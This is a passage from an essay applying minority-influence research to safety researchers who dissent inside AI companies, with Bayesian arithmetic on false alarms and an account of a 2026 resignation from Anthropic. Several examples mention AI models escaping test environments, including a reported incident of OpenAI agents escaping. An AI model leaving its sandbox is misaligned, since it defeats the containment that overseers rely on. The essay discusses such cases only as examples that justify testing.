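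This effect is more modest than conversion, but it could still help a safety-concerned minority. If an evaluator insists that a model has behaved oddly, and her colleagues reread the logs to prove her wrong, they may find what she found. They may also find nothing, because rereading helps only if the logs contain evidence of the behaviour. Similarly, closer attention moved the afterimages towards red-purple only because there was green in the slide.

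Stronger evidence comes from Wendy Wood and four co-authors, who in 1994 pooled 97 experiments on minority influence. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarises the results. Minorities produced small to moderate agreement when researchers asked people directly for their opinion on the issue, and significantly more on indirect measures, where people hardly noticed the connection with what the minority had said. For example, someone who has heard a minority blame companies for pollution may not agree, but may become less inclined to blame individuals. Majorities had more influence than minorities on the direct questions and equal influence on the indirect ones.

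Moscovici was therefore right that a minority's influence is easy to miss, but the pooled results do not support his view that majorities change only what people say in public. Fear of other people's reactions cannot fully explain why people hold back, because they agreed with a minority no more when they answered a direct question privately than when they answered it publicly. Wood and colleagues think people do not want to see themselves as siding with a deviant group. Mara's ten managers, who all respected her and kept quiet because of one another, would have backed her in a secret ballot, but managers who dislike the thought of belonging with "the safety people" might vote against her even then.

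Private change can become public later. The social psychologists Prislin and Filson explain that people may first change their minds on related questions, and that a growing wish to be consistent may then lead them to change on the original question too. A manager who has accepted stricter access controls, outside testers and slower hiring for a risky project may find it increasingly odd to reject a delay.

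Conversion also seems to depend on how people understand the disagreement. In a 1984 experiment by Gabriel Mugny that Butera and colleagues report, a minority had its usual hidden influence on participants who had no explanation for its answers. But when the experimenter had told participants that the task involved optical illusions, the minority had no influence, hidden or open, apparently because they could assume it had fallen for one. Engineers might react the same way to a dispute about whether a test result is genuine. They can assume that the smaller group has made a mistake, and its persistence will not help much unless it can show them the result.

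Even a mistaken minority can be useful. Charlan Nemeth proposed that people who hear a minority disagree consider more sides of a problem, whereas people facing a majority concentrate on the majority's answer. In 1983 she and Wachtler asked groups to find a shape hidden in more complicated figures. Participants copied a majority more often than a minority, but after hearing a minority they found more correct answers that nobody had suggested, whether or not the minority had been right. An engineer who wrongly suspects one component in a launch meeting might similarly lead her colleagues to a fault in another, although they might remember only that she was wrong.

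### Consistent, repetitive or rigid

Someone who always gives the same answer can seem either consistent or inattentive. Butera and colleagues also describe a 1974 experiment in which Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki separated consistency from repetition, using bright and dim blue slides. In one condition the confederates called every slide green. In two others their answer depended on the brightness, for example "green" for the bright slides and "green-blue" for the dim ones. These confederates contradicted the majority less often, but participants thought them more confident and more perceptive, and followed them more. Their answers varied according to a rule that the participants could see, whereas the confederates in the 1969 experiment switched between green and blue without such a rule.

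Rigidity concerns how a minority deals with people who disagree. In a series of experiments, Mugny had people read texts by minority groups, such as environmentalists or opponents of the army. He kept the position in the texts the same but varied the slogans. A rigid group declared itself "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, while a flexible group was "rather" in favour on some of them. Readers thought the two groups equally consistent, but usually agreed more with the flexible one when asked directly. On indirect measures, the two were generally equally influential. In some of the studies, the rigid group had less influence because readers could attribute its stance to its members' peculiarities. A few experiments found a boomerang effect, in which people moved away from the position of a minority they considered dogmatic.

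In a mock-jury experiment by Nemeth, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*, a dissenter who refused to compromise had no effect on the other jurors, while one who compromised moved them towards his position. This counts against the claim that a minority has to refuse every compromise. However, jurors settling a sum of money can agree on an amount between their positions, while a decision about whether to release a model leaves less room for compromise.

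Mugny advised minorities to deal differently with those who set the norms, whom he called power, and those who live under those norms, whom he called the population. He thought a minority should refuse to compromise with power, so that people recognise it as a real alternative, but should negotiate with the population. In an AI developer, the executives correspond to power and most of the other staff to the population. A safety researcher following this advice would hold firm against the chief executive but negotiate with the product team. However, Mugny was thinking of movements that try to win over the public, while a safety researcher often has to persuade the chief executive, who can also dismiss the researcher.

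The broad agreement on AI risk creates another difficulty. *Minority Influence and Degrowth-Oriented Pro-environmental Conflict* (2022) discusses activists who press for norms that everyone already seems to accept. They risk either looking like extremists, utopians or fools, or failing to create any conflict for people to think about. A researcher is in a similar position when she warns an executive of catastrophe and he has already signed the same warning. She is more likely to make him think if she names a decision that his stated view seems to rule out.

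### A colleague who warns before every release

Safety researchers also have a statistical reason to avoid repetition. A warning is evidence of danger only if it is more likely when there is danger than when there isn't. Suppose 5% of a company's releases contain a serious flaw, and a researcher warns before 90% of these. The less often she also warns before safe releases, the more a warning from her should worry her manager.

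Out of 1,000 releases, 50 have a serious flaw, and Mara warns about 45 of them. If she also warns before half of the 950 safe releases, she raises 475 false alarms, so only 45 of her 520 warnings are correct. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.087

Her warning raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to about 9%. If she warns before only a tenth of the safe releases, 95 of her 140 warnings are false alarms and 45 are correct, so a warning raises the probability to about 32%. She finds the same number of flaws in both cases, and is equally sincere and hard-working. If she warned before all 1,000 releases, the probability would stay at 5%, and her manager would learn nothing from her warnings.

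A manager who gives less weight to a colleague with many false alarms is therefore reasoning correctly, but that colleague's warnings can still be worth acting on. In the earlier example, a delay cost $10 million and a flaw did $400 million of damage, so the tests were worth the delay whenever the chance of a flaw exceeded 2.5%. Even if Mara warns before half of the safe releases, the chance of a flaw is about 9% when she warns, so the company should test, and about 1% when she doesn't, so it can release without testing.

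She would also be mistaken to protect her credibility by speaking up only when she is nearly certain. Suppose she warns before only half of the flawed releases and 2% of the safe ones. Then 25 of her 44 warnings are correct, or about 57%, and her managers will probably think very highly of her. But she missed only 5 flaws when she warned before a tenth of the safe releases, and now she misses 25. The 20 additional flaws cost the company $8 billion, while having 96 fewer delays saves it less than $1 billion. She needs a better way of telling flawed releases from safe ones, which may take access to the model or time for tests that only her managers can give her.

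In practice nobody knows these percentages. Colleagues estimate the number of false alarms from memory, and they will tend to include every warning that was followed by a smooth release, even if the warning led engineers to fix the flaw. It would be fairer to count how often tests confirmed the flaw she described.

Consistency in her criteria therefore helps Mara more than consistency in her answers. She could write down before testing that she will object if the model gets out of its test environment even once in 500 attempts, and will otherwise approve the release. If she approves three models and objects to the fourth, her answers differ but her rule stays the same, as with the confederates who responded to brightness. She can also be flexible about the remedy, and accept either a delay or a release without the risky feature. If she changes the threshold, she should explain why, because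 otherwise a threshold that always ends up just below the latest result will look like an excuse.

She may believe, perhaps rightly, that every release is dangerous. In that case she disagrees with her managers' starting estimate of 5%, and warning them before each launch will not settle that disagreement. She would do better to argue once, separately, that the company's whole policy is wrong, and to limit her comments on individual launches to what is unusual about each model.

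### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed

Consistency also means agreement within the minority. Moscovici and Personnaz explain that the earlier experiments always used two confederates because participants could have dismissed a single confederate as eccentric or as having misunderstood the task. When two people independently give the same odd answer, it is harder to blame their personalities, and the slide becomes a more plausible explanation. But when a member changes sides, as Ilya Sutskever did in November 2023, the minority looks less sure of its case.

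Some theorists think a group's influence depends almost entirely on its size. In the models that Butera and colleagues review, minorities and majorities influence people through the same process, and each additional member adds influence, but less than the one before. If influence grew with the square root of the group's size, for instance, four dissenters would have twice the influence of one, and sixteen would have four times as much. In a 2005 analysis, Bond found that such curves mostly fit the data no better than a straight line. Either way, a dissenter has more influence when others visibly dissent too.

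Jacob Coxon had some consistency when he resigned from Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on Tuesday (8 September 2026), according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he had worked on pretraining, so he was not on a safety team. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first".

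Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested, and so had nothing more to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He was two months short of receiving his first shares, which makes it hard to accuse him of acting for money. But a critic could still attribute his warning to his state of mind, since he described the decision in The Irish Times as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that "eventually kind of snapped".

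This became harder when two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Nolan notes that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but that public support from people who stayed was new.

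The three agreed about the danger, but less clearly about what to do. Coxon thought he should leave, and the other two stayed. Marks explained that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Many executives could accept that explanation without changing a launch date.

The three were also not independent in the way that two strangers looking at a slide are. Suppose a second evaluator is as good as the more selective Mara, who warns before 90% of flawed releases and 10% of safe ones. If he examines the model separately and his mistakes are independent of hers, two warnings raise the probability of a flaw from 5% to about 81%. If he trusts Mara and repeats her warning, the probability stays at 32%. AI researchers read the same papers and talk in the same group chats, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than ten separate judgements.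 It is usually stronger evidence than one judgement, since each researcher could have examined the reasoning and rejected it.

Many people may have held Coxon's view for some time without saying so, each believing, like Mara's ten managers, that few others shared it. Social psychologists call this "pluralistic ignorance". Some events after the resignation seem to fit this pattern. According to The Irish Times, other AI workers took their cue from Coxon. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to "slow down", and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Six people said some workers had begun urging top executives to pause.

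People who have kept quiet in public may still be right about what their colleagues think. One member of Anthropic's staff chat, where people already knew each other's views, wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." They may have kept quiet because they feared how outsiders would react, or because they did not want to harm their employer. To demonstrate pluralistic ignorance, a company would have to ask its staff both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think. If 60% wanted a slower pace but staff guessed, on average, that only 25% did, that would be clear evidence of pluralistic ignorance.

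Many of the people concerned at Anthropic already agreed with Coxon, so he did not have to convert them; they needed only a reason to speak. In the slide experiments, everybody started out seeing blue, and the minority had to change the others' minds. In 1980, Moscovici and Personnaz left open the question of how someone "can be made to do outwardly what he accepts inwardly". One answer may be a colleague who speaks first, especially if others quickly join in and nothing bad happens to them.

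### Influence without credit

Even when a majority adopts a minority's idea, it may not think any better of the minority. Psychologists call this social cryptomnesia, in which people know that their society has changed but forget who pressed for the change and how. The usual example is women's right to vote. Most people now take it for granted, but many pay little attention to the suffragettes and still regard feminists as extreme. Butera, Levine and Vernet suggested in 2009 that this forgetting is a final stage of minority influence, after the majority has openly accepted the new view.

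This is unsurprising if minorities mainly have indirect influence. Mara's manager, who added her check to his test plan three weeks after rejecting it, may sincerely believe that he thought of it himself. The company is safer, but Mara's standing is no higher. When she next objects, her colleagues will remember the arguments she lost, not the check they now use. This also distorts her record as Bayesian evidence of her reliability, because some of her correct warnings are no longer credited to her.

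The forgetting may be reversible. Vernet and three colleagues reported, also in 2009, that making people aware of social cryptomnesia reduced hostile sexism and the rejection of feminists. Attitudes to feminism have a much longer history than a dispute over a test plan, so the effect could be weaker in a company. But a company could easily record who first proposed a check.

However, a dissenter who receives no credit may also have had no influence. An AI developer that tightened its test environments after July 2026 may have been responding to an engineer who had asked for this in the spring, or to the news about OpenAI's escaped agents. The same doubt applies to Coxon. Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace on the Saturday after the resignation. The timing is consistent with Coxon having influenced him, but Amodei had written about the risks of AI long before and may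 already have been working on the essay.

Credit can also go to the wrong member of a minority. Axios reported that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the Wednesday, but The Irish Times wrote that his message was not new to people who work on AI. Colleagues who had made the same argument in meetings for years got much less attention, and some of them may have done more to persuade the people who set the launch dates.

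## Colleague or outsider: how social categorisation changes the hearing

Participants in the slide experiments knew almost nothing about the people who called blue slides green, but Mara's colleagues know which team she works in, who she eats lunch with and which open letters she has signed. Some of them have decided what kind of person she is before she speaks. Psychologists use the term social categorisation for seeing a person as a member of a group, especially as "one of us" (the ingroup) or "one of them" (the outgroup). Managers who see Mara as a careful engineer on their own project have a reason to wonder why she disagrees with them, while those who see her as one of the safety people may think they already know why.

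### How people sort their colleagues

The main account of this process is self-categorisation theory, which John Turner and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) treats it as part of a wider approach to groups that emerged in the early 1970s.

According to the theory, everybody belongs to many groups at once, and the situation brings one of them to mind. People tend to see a set of individuals as a group when its members differ little from one another compared with how much they differ from everyone else present. Turner called this the meta-contrast principle and expressed it as a ratio:

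average difference between groups / average difference within groups

Suppose two product managers want 0 and 2 more days of tests before a launch, while Mara and another evaluator want 14 and 16. Managers and evaluators differ by 14 days on average, 7 times the 2-day difference within each pair, so everyone at the meeting will easily see two camps. Then a campaigner joins and demands that the company wait a year. The four employees differ from one another by 10 days on average and from the campaigner by 357, almost 36 times as much. Mara still wants 14 days, but next to the campaigner she looks like one of the managers' own group.

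Numbers alone do not determine whether people apply a category to someone. The person also has to fit what they expect of its members, so colleagues may not see a salesman who asks for a delay as one of the safety people. People also use some categories more readily than others. If a company has just had a public quarrel about safety, its staff will probably think of "the safety people" as soon as somebody mentions a test.

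Turner thought that people expect to agree with those they see as similar to themselves. When a member of their own group disagrees, they become uncertain, and one side may move towards the other. An outsider's disagreement doesn't create this uncertainty, because people can attribute it to the difference in group. Butera and colleagues point out that people can therefore get rid of uncertainty without changing their minds, by deciding that the dissenter was never really one of them. Mara has the best chance of persuading her managers while they see her as a colleague, but that is also when they have the most to gain from calling her an outsider.

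### Messages from the wrong group

Moscovici assumed that minorities owe their hidden influence to being different from their audience. David and Turner (1996), in *Studies in Self-Categorization and Minority Conversion*, tested this with groups their participants really belonged to. They attributed a message to a majority or a minority of either the participants' own group or a rival one. They measured opinions immediately and after a delay in the first study, and publicly and privately in the second.

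Participants who received a message from the rival group moved away from the message, towards a more extreme version of their own group's position. They did this whether the message came from the rival group's majority or its minority, and the reaction was no weaker later or in private. Moscovici's pattern, in which majorities have more influence at once or in public and minorities later or in private, appeared only when the source belonged to the participants' own group, and even then the differences were mostly of degree.

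However, Butera and colleagues note that the message from the participants' own group fitted their existing opinions, while the rival group's contradicted them. Participants may have reacted against the message as much as against the people behind it. These reactions are hard to separate in an AI developer too, because colleagues usually decide that someone is an outsider on safety after hearing her opinions about it.

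In a 1999 follow-up, David and Turner gave feminists a message from an extreme feminist minority and varied only the comparison participants had in mind. Some were thinking about differences among feminists, which should make the extremists look like outsiders. Others were thinking about how feminists differ from everybody else, which should make the extremists look like fellow feminists. After a delay, it was mainly the second group that had moved towards the message. If this carries over to companies, Mara will get a better hearing at a meeting that opens with how the company differs from its more reckless rivals than at one that opens with the quarrel between the product and safety teams.

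### Whose interest it is in

Listeners are also more likely to suspect an outsider's motives. In 1982 Anne Maass, Russell Clark and Gerald Haberkorn compared minorities who differed from their audience only in opinion with "double minorities", who also belonged to a different social category. The double minorities had less influence, and listeners were more likely to think they were arguing in their own interest. For example, men have less reason to suspect self-interest when another man argues for longer maternity leave than when a woman does.

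A safety researcher who asks for more tests is also asking for more work and more importance for safety researchers. A product engineer who asks for the same tests is putting her own deadline at risk, so product managers will find it harder to dismiss her request as self-interested. Judging a request by what the speaker stands to gain is sensible when nobody can check the claim, such as a hunch that a model is dangerous, but not when the evidence is a log file that shows the model leaving its test environment, because the file is the same whoever brings it to the meeting.

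Listeners' own interests also matter. In two experiments that Butera and colleagues describe, Martin and Hewstone (2003) varied whether a proposal would hurt its readers. When it would not, as with legalising voluntary euthanasia, readers thought harder about a minority's arguments than a majority's. The reverse was true when readers expected the proposal to hurt them, as they then did with a single European currency. Employees who own part of their company may therefore pay less attention to the case for a delay when only a few colleagues are making it.

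### The leniency contract

The majority in a group often listens to its own dissenters politely and with an open mind, and in return the dissenters do not expect the majority to give in. William Crano called this arrangement a "leniency contract". Because members of the majority listen without arguing back, some of the arguments influence them, changing their opinions on related subjects first.

The best-known example comes from a 1997 paper by Alvaro and Crano. Students read a message, supposedly from a minority of their fellow students, against letting gay people serve in the military. They did not change their minds about that, but they became more conservative about gun control. The message had not mentioned gun control and the students saw no connection between the two subjects, although earlier surveys had shown that opinions on them went together.

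In a 1998 experiment, Crano and Xin Chen had students read arguments for a proposal they opposed, then measured their opinions immediately and again after a delay. Strong arguments from a minority of the students' own group changed related attitudes first. Attitudes toward the proposal itself changed later, mainly among the students whose related attitudes had changed most.

A manager who thanks Mara for her thoughtful memo and launches on time may be keeping his side of such a contract. Most of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed found product teams agreeable, but many saw little change. Crano's work gives them some reason for hope, because the manager may become stricter about a related issue, such as who can download the model. The students in that work lost nothing by changing their minds a little later, but if Mara is right about a flaw, a manager who changes his mind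 after the launch is too late for that model.

According to Butera and colleagues, people are lenient with a minority in their group as long as it does not threaten the group's existence. A request for two weeks of tests poses no such threat. A researcher who says that the company should not train its next model, or should not exist, is asking her colleagues to give up what makes them a group, and they will probably be less patient with her.

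### When an outsider does better

Other experiments found that outsiders sometimes have as much hidden influence as insiders, or more. Gabriel Mugny and Juan Antonio Pérez's explanation was that people who agree with a disreputable member of their own group risk looking, to themselves and to others, like the same sort of person, but can agree with an outsider without that risk. In a 1985 study of pupils at an all-girls school in Spain, they found that a minority with a bad reputation that wanted to legalise abortion influenced the girls more when its members were outsiders than when they belonged to the girls' own group.

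Butera and colleagues reconcile these results with Turner's theory by considering how much agreeing with a minority threatens people's view of themselves. Minorities from the ingroup do better when the threat is small, and those from the outgroup do better when it is large. A product manager who dreads becoming known as a worrier may therefore reject Mara's warning but accept the same warning from an outside testing company. Executives who hire outside evaluators may benefit from this effect without intending to, but they could also wrongly conclude that their own evaluators had nothing to say.

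A bad reputation does not always prevent influence. Mugny and Pérez (1991), in *The social psychology of minority influence*, describe experiments in which people read a minority's text in favour of abortion, then rated the minority and the majority that opposed it. The minority's argument was based on the principle of tolerance. Some readers had to divide 100 points for tolerance between the two sides, while others could give each side up to 100. Afterwards, opinions on abortion did not differ between the conditions. Opinions on contraception, which the text had not discussed, moved most towards the minority among readers who had rated the two sides separately for tolerance.

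In a further experiment, the readers first rated how feminist each side was. Some then rated how attractive and pleasant the two sides were, and they rated the minority lower than the majority on both. Others rated how young and progressive the two sides were. Yet the minority had more hidden influence on the readers who had rated attractiveness and pleasantness. The effect was again greatest when readers judged the sides separately. Mugny and Pérez conclude that people can look down on a minority and still adopt its principle.

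If something similar happens in companies, an unflattering label may harm a safety researcher less than she fears, provided her colleagues do not treat every gain for safety as a loss for the product. In a launch review, it could help to assess first how well a proposal deals with a risk, and separately how much time it would take. But the experiments tested opinions about abortion and contraception in a classroom. Nobody had to approve a delay, and hidden influence on a related subject would not have helped Mara get one.

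### Critics and black sheep

Groups usually take criticism better from their own members than from outsiders. In 2002 Matthew Hornsey, Tina Oppes and Alicia Svensson had people read comments about a group they belonged to, and varied whether the speaker was also a member. Readers were less defensive about the same criticism when it came from a member, but they welcomed praise equally from members and outsiders. Hornsey called this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

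In later experiments by Hornsey and Armin Imani, Australians' reactions to criticism of their country depended on whether they thought the critic wanted to help, and they generally gave other Australians the benefit of the doubt. Expertise did not explain the difference, since Australians reacted about as badly to foreigners who had lived in Australia for a long time as to foreigners who had not. In other work by Hornsey and his colleagues, critics from inside the group lost much of their advantage if they seemed not to care about the group.

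Research on the "black sheep effect" seems to point the other way. In 1988 José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens asked Belgian students to judge likeable and unlikeable people who were either Belgian or North African. The students rated likeable Belgians higher than likeable North Africans, but unlikeable Belgians lower than unlikeable North Africans. One explanation is that unlikeable Belgians reflected badly on the students' own group.

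The two results are compatible, because a critic may be defending the group's standards, whereas a black sheep breaks them. How colleagues judge a critic therefore depends largely on what they think their standards are. If a company has promised to test every model thoroughly, Mara can ask for more tests as a loyal employee. But if its staff see themselves as a team in a race they must win, the same request seems disloyal, and colleagues may judge her more harshly than they would judge a journalist who made it.

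The black sheep effect is also stronger when the broken norm matters to the group and when the people judging identify strongly with the group. So a contractor may be indifferent to Mara's objection while someone who believes deeply in the company's mission is furious. Isabel Pinto and her colleagues found in 2010 that groups were also harder on deviant full members than on deviant newcomers, who could still learn. Hornsey's experiments suggest that a dissenter can reduce the hostility by making her commitment to the group obvious before she criticises it. This is harder for an engineer who thinks her company does more harm than good, because she would have to pretend.

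### Explaining the person instead of the argument

Colleagues can avoid a dissenter's argument without placing her in another group, by attributing it to her character. Psychologists call this psychologisation. For example, Mara has found two cases in which a model left its test environment, and her manager says that she has always been a worrier. Even if he says it kindly, he has changed the subject from the model to Mara, and nothing she reports about the model can prove him wrong about her.

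Papastamou and Mugny note in *Psychologisation, conflit, et influence minoritaire* that a minority has neither power nor recognised competence, so it depends on its firmness, which psychologisation attacks. In his experiments, Papastamou asked some readers of a minority's text to work out what its writers were like as people. The text influenced them less than it influenced readers who had concentrated on its content. According to Simply Psychology's summary of this research, psychologisation lets the majority avoid the substance of the minority's case.

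When an anxious colleague raises many false alarms, the false alarms justify giving his warnings less weight, and a manager can count them without considering his anxiety. Calling someone anxious becomes unfair when it replaces that count. People can easily do this without noticing, because they generally attribute their opponents' opinions to less rational causes than their friends' opinions.

Critics of AI companies do the same to those who stay. In a 2025 online discussion about whether safety researchers at these companies should publicly call for a ban on more powerful AI, the two people who started it suggested that a researcher who kept quiet might really be there for "a fun job with a good salary". That is probably true of some researchers, but one who worked at Google DeepMind had given other reasons for staying quiet in public. He thought that a ban was politically out of reach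 and that he could do more good inside the company. He asked his critics to remember that he might simply disagree with them.

### Refusals that sound like accusations

A colleague who refuses to take part in something on principle can cause resentment without criticising anyone. Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez (2008) showed this in four studies of "moral rebels". In one, participants acted as detectives and had to pick the most likely burglar from three suspects, with the evidence pointing to the only Black suspect. The participants then learned about someone who had refused to choose because the task was racist. Those who had done the task disliked the rebel, but people who had only watched did not.

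In another study with the same structure, participants who had agreed to give a speech against their own convictions disliked a person who had refused, while uninvolved observers liked the refuser better than someone who had obeyed. A third study suggested that participants disliked the rebel because they expected the rebel to look down on them. In the fourth, the dislike disappeared when the researchers first asked participants to describe a trait or value that was important to them, presumably because thinking about their good qualities made them feel less threatened.

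At an AI developer, the people who have done the task are the engineers who trained the model. If a colleague refuses to work on the next one because it might kill people, they may take this as an accusation that they have been helping to kill people. The public did not train the model, so they can admire her without feeling accused. This could partly explain why some dissenters are more popular outside their companies than inside. It also suggests that requests like Mara's cause less resentment than refusals, since an engineer can grant her two weeks of tests without thinking badly of himself.

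The studies measured the first reactions of strangers. Colleagues who have worked with a dissenter for years know whether she looks down on them, and she can tell them that she doesn't. But many people joined AI companies because they were worried about the technology, and a dissenter's refusal may hurt them more than it would somebody who had never thought about it. They may not welcome being told that their motives are good but that they have failed by their own standards.

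### "Doomers", "decels" and effective altruists

No published experiment seems to have tested any of these effects inside an AI developer, though one would be fairly easy to run. The safety team and the engineers who built a model could write a warning together. The company would then show it to 200 managers, truthfully telling half of them that the safety team helped to write it and the other half that the engineers did, and ask each manager how many days of tests to approve. If the first group approved four days on average and the second approved seven, naming the safety team instead of the engineers would have reduced testing by three days. So far, the only evidence from these companies is accounts of how people in them talk about each other.

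Some of this talk uses labels such as "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Another is "decel", short for "decelerationist", which people who want faster progress use for those who want to slow down. Both are usually insults, and they sort people into types by their opinions. "Doomer" also suggests a gloomy temperament, so calling someone a doomer both casts them as an outsider and attributes their view to their psychology.

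"Effective altruist" is different because some people apply it to themselves. Effective altruism is a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, and catastrophe from AI is one of its main concerns. Two of the OpenAI board members who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had ties to it. To colleagues who had wanted Altman back, the label probably came to suggest a rival loyalty as well as a set of beliefs.

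In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI since 2019, describes two camps at the company: "Boomers", who wanted to build and release AI quickly, and "Doomers", who feared that it could destroy humanity. In 2023, she and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that Altman had called the company's competing groups "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff. When a chief executive uses that word, employees have good reason to think that others see the company the same way. Yet both of Hao's camps believed that extremely powerful AI was coming and that it mattered enormously who built it, so they were one group compared with people who thought the whole idea was science fiction.

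Labels also make people look more alike than they are. An OpenAI employee in the 2025 discussion thought the danger from superintelligence was well worth worrying about, but that the chance of it killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny. The same person was happy to speed up OpenAI's research and opposed a pause, but would have supported a ban on dangerous superintelligence before anyone built it. A manager who labelled this colleague a "doomer", or the opposite, would get roughly half of these views wrong. Critics simplify too. The discussion's opening post condensed one author's many private talks with friends into a single dialogue, and called the friend's employer "EvilCorp".

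A similar division separates "AI safety" staff, who mostly worry about catastrophes, from "AI ethics" staff, who mostly worry about harms such as discrimination and surveillance, though the two groups might have been allies. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Timnit Gebru and three of her co-authors on a well-known paper about language models did not see the signatories as fellow members of a minority, and replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms that AI was already causing.

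Safety and ethics staff do disagree about priorities, since a company with one free evaluator has to decide whether she checks a model for racial bias or for assistance with biological weapons. But a product manager with a deadline may see both groups as the people who want to delay the launch. By the meta-contrast principle, the two groups should find it easier to work together when they compare themselves with the product manager than when they compare their budgets with each other. Working together would give them greater numbers, and their colleagues could not easily attribute a shared objection to membership of one movement when it came from people with different worries and different friends.

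### A close-knit community

People may see the safety community as outsiders because it keeps to itself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that until recently most academics regarded researchers who worried about catastrophe as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared the academics' suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

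Much of the community's money comes from a few donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on preparing for advanced AI since January 2024 and is also the main funder of Transformer. Many researchers live in or near San Francisco and have friends, former colleagues or partners at the companies whose work they are supposed to judge. They often publish on their own internet forums instead of in academic journals. To join the more selective of these, the AI Alignment Forum, an author must win existing members' trust, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

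Safety-concerned communities also sort people into insiders and outsiders. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing applicants for his team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he knew than to check "a random person from the internet". Choosing acquaintances saves time, which matters to people who think there is little time left. But an engineer who shares the community's worries and has no friends in it may be an outsider there as well as at work.

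Members of a small circle are likely to share the same mistakes, so a manager has good reason to ask someone outside it to check their warnings. Transformer cites researchers who fear that people genuinely concerned about AI will see signs of dangerous behaviour too readily, especially when a few authors write most of the papers. These researchers take the risk of such behaviour seriously and ask for better evidence of it.

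A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's future benefits than for claims about its drawbacks. If safety papers face stricter review than optimistic ones, executives should not take the small number of safety papers as a sign that only a small clique is worried. The field is also growing. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and many of the new applicants presumably knew nobody in the field beforehand.

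### Dissent at little cost

Some employees find they can say what they think. An Anthropic employee in the 2025 discussion thought that a worldwide halt to AI progress for several decades would be much better than the current course, and regularly said so inside the company. They found that this did not hurt them much socially, but did not expect the same to be true at other AI developers.

Self-categorisation theory offers a simple explanation. Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes AI risk most seriously, so an employee who fears catastrophe is close to what the group thinks it stands for. The same person might seem odd at a company that prides itself on speed. This is one report, however, and employees who had suffered badly for dissenting may have been less willing to say so in public.

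Others in the discussion were more careful. The researcher from Google DeepMind thought that a memo to colleagues would cause much less trouble than a public statement. He feared that senior people would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening even to those who had said nothing, though he did not expect a company to fire anyone for speaking out. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being vaguely afraid to speak publicly while working there, though in hindsight there had often been nothing definite to fear.

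Safety researchers at AI companies also face opposite demands from their employers and from the community that shares their fears. The people who started the discussion wanted that community to praise employees who publicly opposed the race to build more powerful AI and to be deeply sceptical of those who did not. An employee who speaks out may embarrass her company, but if she stays silent, her friends in the community may treat her as a black sheep. Some people, however, did not make agreement a condition of membership. One participant rejected any ban or pause but still supported an OpenAI researcher who had spoken against the race, and wanted AI companies to let their staff speak freely about it.

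In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, many more employees did so. An Anthropic employee wrote in a staff chat that it was "a good thing" that he had made their conversation public, which suggests that the employee did not see him as a black sheep. The Irish Times carried an article in which the investor Roy Bahat said that "sober researchers" who had prided themselves on being even-handed now sounded terrified. Such people are harder to dismiss as doomers because they do not fit the type.

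Some of them also began to organise across companies. One group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wanted to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Its members could therefore present themselves as loyal to promises their employers had already made, and the other side as breaking them. It is less clear whether executives accepted that description. According to The Irish Times, many of the employees who discussed what to do met in encrypted chats and at private dinners as well as in office channels, so at least some seem to have doubted that everyone at work would see them as colleagues with a concern.

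## Standing and bargaining power

A manager who thinks of Mara as one of the safety people may still give her two weeks of tests because she has standing or bargaining power. She has standing, which is a source of legitimacy, if she found the bug that would have ruined last year's launch and he feels he owes her a hearing. She has bargaining power, or leverage, if she is one of the few people who understand the company's training software and he has heard that a competitor wants to hire her.

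The two reasons lead him to do different sums. In the earlier example, the delay cost $10 million and a flaw did $400 million of damage. A manager who is weighing her reasons should grant the delay if

chance of a flaw × $400 million > $10 million

while a manager who is afraid of losing her should grant it if

chance that she leaves × cost of losing her > $10 million

A manager may approve a safety-concerned employee's tests because they might find a flaw, or because she would be hard to replace if she left. The second reason doesn't depend on the chance of a flaw. He could think her tests pointless and still approve them, and he would approve any other demand of hers that cost as much. In practice managers often have both reasons, since a company may find someone hard to replace because her judgement is good.

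### Idiosyncrasy credit

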